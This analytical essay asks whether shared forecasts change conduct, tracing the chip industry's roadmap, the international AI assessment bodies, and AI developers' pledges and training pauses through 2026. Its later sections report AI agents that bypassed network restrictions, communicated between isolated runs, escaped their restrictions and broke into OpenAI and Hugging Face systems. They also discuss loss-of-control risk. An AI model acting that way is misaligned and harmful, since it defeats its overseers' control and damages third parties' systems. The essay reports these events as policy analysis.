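Chipmakers have worked from a shared forecast on a much larger scale. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. To keep up that pace, manufacturers had to print ever smaller features. Each generation of chips needed new printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, wafers and measuring instruments, which each took years to develop and mostly came from different companies.

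Suppose a lens maker could be ready for the next generation of chips in 1999 and a chemical company in 2001. Nobody can make the chips until both are ready, so the lens maker would wait two years to earn anything from its investment. If it foresees this, it will slow down, and then the chemical company has no reason to hurry either. This is an assurance game in which the firms cooperate by moving faster, and both would do better if each could count on the other to be ready in 2000.

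The industry solved the problem by publishing target dates. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, organised the first national roadmap in 1992 and new ones in 1994 and 1997. Its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then joined, and from 1999 they jointly produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. A full edition came out every odd-numbered year, with an update in between. Hundreds of engineers from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories wrote it, in separate groups for printing, wiring, testing and so on. Their tables listed what each part of the process would have to achieve in each of the next 15 years. They coloured a box red when nobody knew how to meet the requirement, so suppliers and university laboratories could see which problems the industry would pay to have solved.

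The forecast could therefore help bring about what it predicted. Suppliers prepared for the date, and their customers planned factories for it, because each group expected the other to be ready. Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. The best evidence that companies used the roadmap as a target is that they kept trying to beat it. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 130-nanometre features for 2004. The 1997 edition moved the date to 2003, the 1999 edition moved it to 2002, and the 2001 edition listed the chips for 2001. Any company that expected its rivals to meet the schedule had a reason to plan to be early.

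It's much harder to tell how much the roadmap sped up progress. Chips had been improving at a similar rate for almost 30 years before its first edition. Intel and AMD were also competing fiercely in the late 1990s, when progress quickened. The economist Kenneth Flamm has suggested that coordination through the roadmap contributed to that quickening, but there was no comparable chip industry without a roadmap to test this against.

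The failures are more informative, because they show that a shared date was not enough when companies stood to lose by meeting it or when the technical problem was too hard. Roadmaps in the 2000s scheduled a move to wafers 450 millimetres across for about 2012. Larger wafers would have saved chipmakers money, but the equipment companies would have had to pay for much of the development and could then have expected to sell fewer machines. They delayed, and the industry never made the move. Early roadmaps also treated extreme ultraviolet printing as a candidate for use before 2010. Everyone involved wanted it, but the physics was so difficult that mass production began only in 2019.

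The international roadmap ended in 2016, when its sponsors published their last edition. More than 20 companies had made the most advanced chips around the turn of the century. By 2016 only four did, and they could settle their plans privately with a few suppliers. Their customers no longer wanted the same thing either, since a phone needs a chip that saves power and a data centre needs one that handles enormous amounts of data. Shrinking the features had also stopped making chips much faster, because of the heat. The last edition's authors expected ordinary shrinking to stop paying for itself after 2021. (The engineers' association IEEE runs a successor with a broader scope.)

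The roadmap worked without policing because a supplier that missed the date lost its customers, and one that beat it was usually rewarded. A schedule for restraint would not enforce itself in this way. Companies would still be rewarded for being early, even though being early would now break the agreement. Without checks and penalties, the agreed dates would tend to move earlier, as the roadmap's did. OpenAI's proposal that companies publish the perplexity of their models over time could also speed up development. Companies might use the shared curve to decide when to slow down, or investors might use it to ask why a company was behind.

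The industry's dependence on many specialised suppliers could help restraint, though. While extreme ultraviolet machines were late, every leading chipmaker, whatever its plans, had to print a single layer in several passes, which was slower and more expensive. A limit on something all AI developers need would likewise slow even those that had agreed to nothing, at least until they found a way around it. But the suppliers would have to want the limit or be forced to accept it, and their income depends on selling more.

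## The international AI assessment bodies and what they have changed

Academics write most international assessments of AI. They write them for governments, most of which control no frontier developer. The chip roadmaps, by contrast, were written by engineers at the companies that had to keep up with them. The two main AI assessments are the International AI Safety Report, which began at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first findings in July 2026.

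### How governments came to have two bodies

Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" are older than ChatGPT. In 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI modelled on the climate panel. The US resisted the idea in the G7, and a looser network of experts called the Global Partnership on AI started in 2020 instead. In October 2023, a group that included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also proposed a panel like the IPCC, which would establish facts and leave policy to governments.

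Two weeks later Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks. The British government commissioned a report on the state of the science and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. Pouget and colleagues had recommended roughly this division in 2024, with a broad process under the UN and a narrower, independent one for the risks of advanced AI.

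| Feature | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | About 100 experts led by the chair | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Vote on the members and discuss the findings |
| Who settles the text | The chair and the writers | The members |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
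| Published by December 2026 | An interim report (2024), two full reports (2025 and 2026) and two short updates (2025) | A preliminary report and one thematic brief (both 2026) |

### The International AI Safety Report

Government nominees can criticise drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but they can't veto any of its text. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first of the report's two updates, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks, and the second, in November, covered safeguards.

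The second full edition, published in February 2026, reported that models had kept improving, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision, though they still failed at some easy tasks. It said that progress up to 2030 might slow down, continue at the same rate, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate AI research. According to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, there was not enough data to tell whether attackers or defenders had gained more from AI's hacking skills.

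The writers reported that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. They themselves judged in February that existing systems were not yet capable enough for this to happen, but were improving in the relevant skills.

These three futures, like a forecast that gives a range of years, are more useful to governments making preparations than to a developer deciding on its next model, and the report's readers are mainly governments. The US backed the first edition, but Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that it had declined to back the second.

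### The UN panel

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the US, China and Germany. They serve in a personal capacity. Some have worked in industry, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the US and Paraguay against. An American diplomat said the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate, but the two American members still took their seats.

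The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the members had written it in about a month and a half. The report's data end in May.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI progress had not slowed and might be speeding up. The best model's score on Epoch AI's index had risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before. In one set of tests, AI agents beat human researchers at AI engineering tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The panel noted that models had improved since those tests,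 so the results understate what current models can do.

Its view of the future is much less precise. The members expect larger models and early AI agents in the short term, networks of agents in the medium term, and systems that improve themselves in the long term. They give no dates or probabilities for these stages, so two readers could accept all of this and still disagree by 20 years about when self-improving systems will arrive.

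On governance, the panel found that some leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed a level of risk, but they define that level themselves, and there are no standard tests or outside checks to confirm it. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It recommended that evaluators examine the whole system, including its tools and users, instead of the model alone.

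The members also couldn't say with confidence whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to faster growth, or what AI will do to employment overall. They think AI is making it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons, but don't know how much this has raised the danger.

### Advice without recommendations

The General Assembly told the panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. At the launch, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. He pointed out that the US government had withdrawn two Anthropic models and reinstated them the previous night. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the panel's restraint allowed governments in Washington, Beijing and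 Manila to use the report.

In practice, it is hard to offer options without appearing to recommend some of them. The panel calls regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and describes a UN platform as one promising place for it. This is close to a recommendation, and the panel is a UN body with an interest in where that dialogue takes place. Its first thematic brief, published in September, again offered options rather than recommendations, but the UN's own news service reported it under the title *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

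The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, deals with an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in its security training and tests bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate when a severe loss of control might happen or how likely it was.

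In February, the International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems couldn't cause a loss of control. By September, in the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio was describing a real case that had met all the conditions for one: a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The two statements differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The International AI Safety Report meant a situation with no clear way back, whereas the panel counts any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. But the panel's tone was also clearly more alarmed, mainly because of a single well-documented incident.

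### Disputes over design

Unlike the IPCC, neither AI body needs governments to approve its text line by line. The preliminary report carries a notice that it doesn't represent the views of the UN or of any government, so a government can ignore it without contradicting itself. But if approval had been required, the US would probably have blocked the text, and the panel could not have finished in six weeks. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and declines if it loses the balance between them.

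Members can also agree too cautiously. Ressa called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. Suppose four members put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%. All four can agree that the chance is at least 1%, but their average is 16.5%, so a reader who takes 1% as the group's estimate will be misled. Printing all four figures would be much more informative. The panel's mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, so it could do this in later reports. The panel's economics chapter comes closest, giving the range of growth forecasts and reporting that experts disagree less about how fast AI will advance than about how labour markets will absorb it.

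Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued in 2025 that existing bodies collect and summarise evidence, but that AI has no process for the research community to form a consensus. He proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, produce consensus statements on policy questions, starting with pilots. Many NeurIPS participants work for frontier developers, so the statements would reach people who build the models, but critics could object that companies were assessing themselves. Bommasani responds to the concern that AI researchers disagree too much for this by arguing that climate scientists had to build their consensus too.

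The preliminary report's breadth is another problem. It covers seven fields in about 60 pages, with topics including farming, children's rights and mistranslation. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, for example, machine translation has rendered smallpox as syphilis. These topics affect far more people today than frontier training runs do, and they give most UN members a reason to take part. According to UN figures in the report, 118 countries are not engaged in the main discussions of AI governance. But an executive deciding whether to delay a model would find little in the report to help. The International AI Safety Report is more useful for that decision, and the thematic briefs could be too.

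Yearly reports also age quickly. If task length doubles every 4.6 months, as the panel estimated, it grows about sixfold between one annual report and the next. Task length would have grown by about a sixth even in the month or so between the panel's last data and its launch. The brief on the OpenAI incident appeared roughly two months after the incident ended, which is fast for an international body. The panel managed this by publishing an unedited version and correcting it later.

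Its speed also depended on what others had disclosed. For the brief, the panel relied on accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and published research. It has no power to demand a company's records. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still have reported the attack, but outsiders would have known much less about what the agents did beforehand. After the brief came out, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, encouraged experts from frontier developers to engage further with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, but they are free to decline.

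Agreement between the two bodies is also weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Bengio helps to lead both. He has warned publicly about catastrophic AI risk since 2023. Both reports include a version of Collingridge's argument, called the evidence dilemma, that clear evidence of a danger may come too late. The argument may well be right, but as the earlier voting example showed, two verdicts that rest on the same judgement protect against error little better than one. Their agreement would be more informative if a co-chair were more sceptical of catastrophic risk.

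### Laws that drew on the reports

California provides one documented example of an international assessment contributing to a law. In June 2025, a group of experts appointed by the governor published a report on frontier AI policy that drew on the International AI Safety Report, among many other sources. The legislature cited the group's work in a law it passed that September, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

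This is evidence that an international assessment informed a law, but it doesn't show that the assessment caused the law to be passed. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, three months before the interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared. The governor vetoed that bill and then consulted the experts. At most, their report helped determine what kind of law he would sign.

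In Europe, the influence of the International AI Safety Report is hard to separate from that of its chair, Bengio. He led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code requires signatories to assess and reduce their models' most serious risks. Many of its ideas resemble those in the report, but Bengio and the other drafters could have included them without the report.

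In 2025, scientists from several countries, including the US and China, also used the first edition's findings as the basis for the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. The list may have influenced what some laboratories study, but no developer had to change its plans because of it.

### What states did after the UN report

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Ressa had told reporters that states would do the prescribing there, but the meeting did not produce the shared rules that Guterres wanted. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he was still asking states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

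Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked governments to develop the framework within a year, though his term ends in December 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). It would not be a treaty or a regulation. Poor countries need the help, since they have six teams for responding to computer security incidents between them, while rich countries have 500. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted comparable assessments and common terminology. These would make it easier to compare test results between countries.

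The summit had no planned negotiated outcome and excluded military uses. Its final call urged governments and investors to spend more on AI capacity in developing countries. This would help those countries test models and respond to incidents, but wouldn't require any developer to change how it trains its next model. The UN panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

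On 21 September, 22 countries led by Norway and Finland declared that AI must remain under human control. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. By 20 November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed the declaration. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

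The panel published its brief on the same day, but the brief can't have prompted the signatories' text, which they must have negotiated beforehand. The July report might have contributed, as might the attack on Hugging Face, which had been public knowledge since July. That same week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. Gill counted 135 national leaders who raised AI during the General Assembly's main week, up from three in 2017. This is strong evidence that leaders were paying attention to AI, but the incidents would have drawn much of that attention without any panel.

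### The governments that matter most

Few of the countries that signed the Norwegian and Finnish call could slow frontier AI development by themselves. According to the panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the US and 15% is in China.

President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the US rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports. In the same speech he called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He rejected the evidence as well as the UN's authority, which undoes much of what a public assessment is meant to achieve. Guterres had presented the July report by saying that "we can no longer say we did not know". Every government received the report, but the US had announced that it didn't believe such warnings, so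 the danger could not become common knowledge among governments.

China's representative at the UN, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation and for open-source technology, and criticised powers that try to keep their technological lead through monopoly. This position is friendlier to the UN, but it doesn't commit China to limiting its own developers.

Days later, the two governments agreed to hold their own talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not agree to slow development. Both may find the panel's definitions or its account of the OpenAI incident useful in those talks, since American and Chinese scientists have already accepted them. But the talks don't depend on the panel, and the US chose this two-way format while rejecting the UN's.

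A report published on 10 November by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, criticised international efforts since Bletchley. According to Kommersant, which relied on the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, the report found that the talks had made no progress and that the declarations had neither legal force nor practical effect on standards. It also complained that the discussion had moved from safety to economic benefits, and that the US and China both treat AI as a contest they have to win. This is a fair judgement on binding rules between countries, but it is too harsh on the assessments themselves, which governments didn't have in 2023 and which have since informed at least one state's law.

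In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron of France argued that AI companies should have to accept the principles of a French declaration on AI security before they can sell in a market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies had signed the declaration. Other governments could impose this condition without waiting for the United States or China. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban put similar pressure on countries that had not joined. If the EU adopted such a condition, it would affect American and Chinese developers that want European customers, whatever their governments thought of the UN, though a developer could still train a more dangerous model for use at home.

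## What AI developers did after shared warnings, 2023 to 2026

Heads of AI companies signed warnings and pledges long before Macron's declaration. Each gives some evidence on whether shared assessment changes conduct, because outsiders can compare what the signatories asked for or promised with what the developers then did. There is no control group, because no comparable industry went without the warnings. Most explanations of why a company paused also come from the company itself.

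### Letters and pledges before 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk.

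The letter did not stop companies from developing new models. Nobody released a clearly better model than GPT-4 in the next six months, but that was because OpenAI had a large lead and its competitors were hurrying to catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he had rejected the letter. According to Inc. Russia, he complained that it missed most of the technical nuance and didn't explain where a pause was needed. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared, and it released its first model in November.

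In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because developers had no good use for the extra time. He says models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. The argument suited his company, which was behind at the time, but it is at least consistent with his support for slowing down now that models are far more capable.

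In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, for example, to test models before release, protect trained parameters from theft and find ways to mark AI-generated content, but none of the commitments limited how fast they advanced.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On protecting parameters from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its parameters well but did not disclose how would also have scored zero, so the study measured disclosure at least as much as compliance. Still, Anthropic delayed training in November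 2026 partly because it wanted better protection for its parameters, more than three years after it had promised to invest in this.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four others, made commitments that could have affected how fast they developed AI. They agreed to publish frameworks stating the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of these frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%.

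Those scores are for documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its document. In May 2025 Anthropic applied tighter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed a capability threshold for help with weapons. The threshold clearly changed what the developer did, but it led to more protection rather than a halt, and Anthropic had adopted its framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Other promises had less effect. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time.

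In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but the heads of the leading developers did not. That same month OpenAI set a goal of building, by March 2028, an AI system that could do research on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Within two months of the statement, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model.

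Anthropic's framework originally included a promise to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company removed that promise in February 2026, after 29 months. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Because first place was changing hands about every seven weeks, the new version would rarely require a pause. The company had concluded, in effect, that holding back alone would achieve too little to justify the sacrifice. The game models predict that a promise will fail in this way when rivals have not matched it.

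### Calls to slow down and actual pauses in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," says Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

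A few days later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post proposing an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. They also lowered their expectations for March 2028, when they now thought AI systems might do a significant part of OpenAI's research alongside its human researchers. But the same post still listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, as The Decoder observed.

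The employees' statement followed in July. Its signatories also included Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it as companies, according to Inc. Russia. However, the statement called on the US government to act and required nothing of the companies, so they could support it without changing what they did. Schulman went further in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, saying he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

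That month OpenAI also disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the first pauses came soon after.

| When (2026) | What the company did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused training of one model | The model had taken part in the break-in |
| August | OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | It was tightening security after the same incident |
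| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had escaped its restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January | No incident, according to Amodei |

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, asking developers to admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits on unchecked progress, and the US to seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one measure it could take alone. OpenAI promised to do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

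Other companies were less willing to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns. Hassabis had said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, named him in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* among the prominent leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down. That support does not commit Google to slowing down until its competitors agree to do the same.

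By 14 September President Trump had rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). But on 29 September he signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents it as support for steps similar to the evaluators he had proposed. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force, and is too recent for anyone to have scored compliance with it.

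The channel for reporting AI incidents that the US and China agreed on that month doesn't limit the speed of AI development either. It may still matter more than another joint declaration, because the American companies have so far reacted much more to incidents than to warnings. If a Chinese developer had an accident like OpenAI's, its American rivals could learn about it sooner, if both governments used the channel honestly and passed the information on.

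New models kept coming out during these months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. It released Astra 6.2 and a companion model, Sol 6.2, within two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Google released Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, which early users praised highly in reactions collected by Zvi. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it disclosed its delay. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI improved its model's behaviour between versions 6.1 and 6.2, so shelving 6.1 may have led to a real correction or only to a short wait.

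### The statements of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect its parameters and improve the model's alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

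Anthropic also moved technical staff into safety and security work, postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another while tests continued. It planned to try a short waiting period before letting new models help build their successors. But smaller research projects went on as before, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The delay might therefore set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since the company can use what it learns in the meantime when training starts.

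Some of the essay's other proposals would require legislation. Amodei wanted the US government to be able to block the training or deployment of dangerous models, and asked Congress to limit how quickly developers could use new models to train better ones. But he called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay hours later. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would relax these limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it, as Constantin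 (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic's essay was more specific and gave the government a role that OpenAI's did not mention, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. This statement fits an assurance game, but a developer that preferred to race could say the same. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence. The company claims that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it has published no estimate.

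### Whether capabilities have slowed

If all this had slowed progress in frontier AI, the slowdown should eventually appear in Epoch AI's capabilities index. The table shows four models that led the index and how fast the top score rose from each one to the next.

| Model | Date | Score | Rise per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.4 |
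| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

The last column depends partly on the choice of models, so Epoch's own trend of 14 points a year since September 2024 is a better guide to the recent rate. By either measure, progress on the index had not slowed by September 2026. It was faster after the 2023 letter, the Seoul commitments and the superintelligence statement than before. They did not stop the acceleration, though progress might have been faster still without them.

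The index can't yet be used to judge the pauses of autumn 2026, because the models released in September had largely finished training before then. Even later scores may not reveal a six-week delay. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and Epoch's score for one model, o1, has differed by 0.4 points between editions. The index also tracks the best model from any company, so if Anthropic is six weeks late and Google isn't, the top score may not change. A lasting slowdown from 14 points a year to 10 would be easier to detect, since the top score would be four points below the old trend after a year.

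Six weeks is also short given how much faster development has become. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks and then continued at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make 77% more progress than in a full year at the old speed. The real delay affects only part of its work, so the loss should be smaller.

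### What moved the companies

The security incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. Researchers and public figures had issued warnings for more than three years without any visible slowdown, but OpenAI stopped training the model involved soon after the July break-in. According to Inc. Russia, Altman compared the break-in to science fiction and said no earlier incident had affected him so strongly. The September pause also followed a series of incidents. Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so the engineers could work on security. A company that has just lost control of its own agents has an immediate reason to stop and repair its systems, even if it cares little about anyone's assessment of AI in general.

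But the incidents can't explain everything, because both companies called for ways to slow development in June, before the break-in became public. They said they were responding to how quickly AI was taking over AI research, which they knew from their own laboratories. Altman, who had dismissed the 2023 letter, told staff in September that OpenAI could adjust its pace, possibly with others, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). He had also discussed the industry's pace with White House officials in July.

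Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one led to Anthropic's delay. In September he had said he wanted to slow down because AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer, and because the agents at OpenAI had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that every frontier developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

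His description of those agents drew on METR's investigation, so an independent account of a rival's accident seems to have influenced how Anthropic saw its own risk. This is the best evidence so far that a shared assessment can change a developer's beliefs and then its conduct. It also suggests that incidents and assessments can jointly explain such a change. The incident gave METR something to investigate, and the investigation made it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the incident as OpenAI's mistake.

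The evidence is still incomplete. Anthropic delayed training in a month when its rivals were releasing models, as one would expect if its view of its own risk had changed. However, it hasn't published estimates of that risk from before and after METR's investigation. It also had evidence from similar but less severe incidents involving its own models. METR's later finding about Anthropic's speed relied on data the company already had, so the public may have learned more from that report than Anthropic did.

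The employees' statement is even harder to assess, because it became public in the same month as the break-in. Companies may have acted because a widely held private worry had become common knowledge, or because of the break-in, and the timing would be about the same either way. The statement did supply the word "pacing", and Amodei took the title of his essay from that word and the campaign's name.

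Employees could also influence the companies. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company has good reason to worry about what they think of it. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. According to Exame, his post received more than 150 million views, and within days Altman spoke to his staff about slowing down.

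Amodei describes how the job market might spread safer practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Zvi likes the idea but notes that applicants may praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit, which would give its rivals an exaggerated impression of what researchers want.

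The prospect of legislation probably mattered more in November than in September. In mid-September, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported fears that the chance to regulate AI in the US was disappearing as the midterm elections approached. The Democrats then won sweeping victories, which made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. A company that expects a law has reason to propose its wording and to show that it can already comply. Amodei published his outline for legislation together with Anthropic's voluntary steps, and described those steps as a start towards following it. But the elections can't explain OpenAI's training pauses, which came earlier.

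Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay, 11 days after it became a public company. The rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, because the shares had fallen the week before and Reuters reported that same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. But investors don't always have a reason to prefer speed, since a serious accident could cost them far more than six weeks of training.

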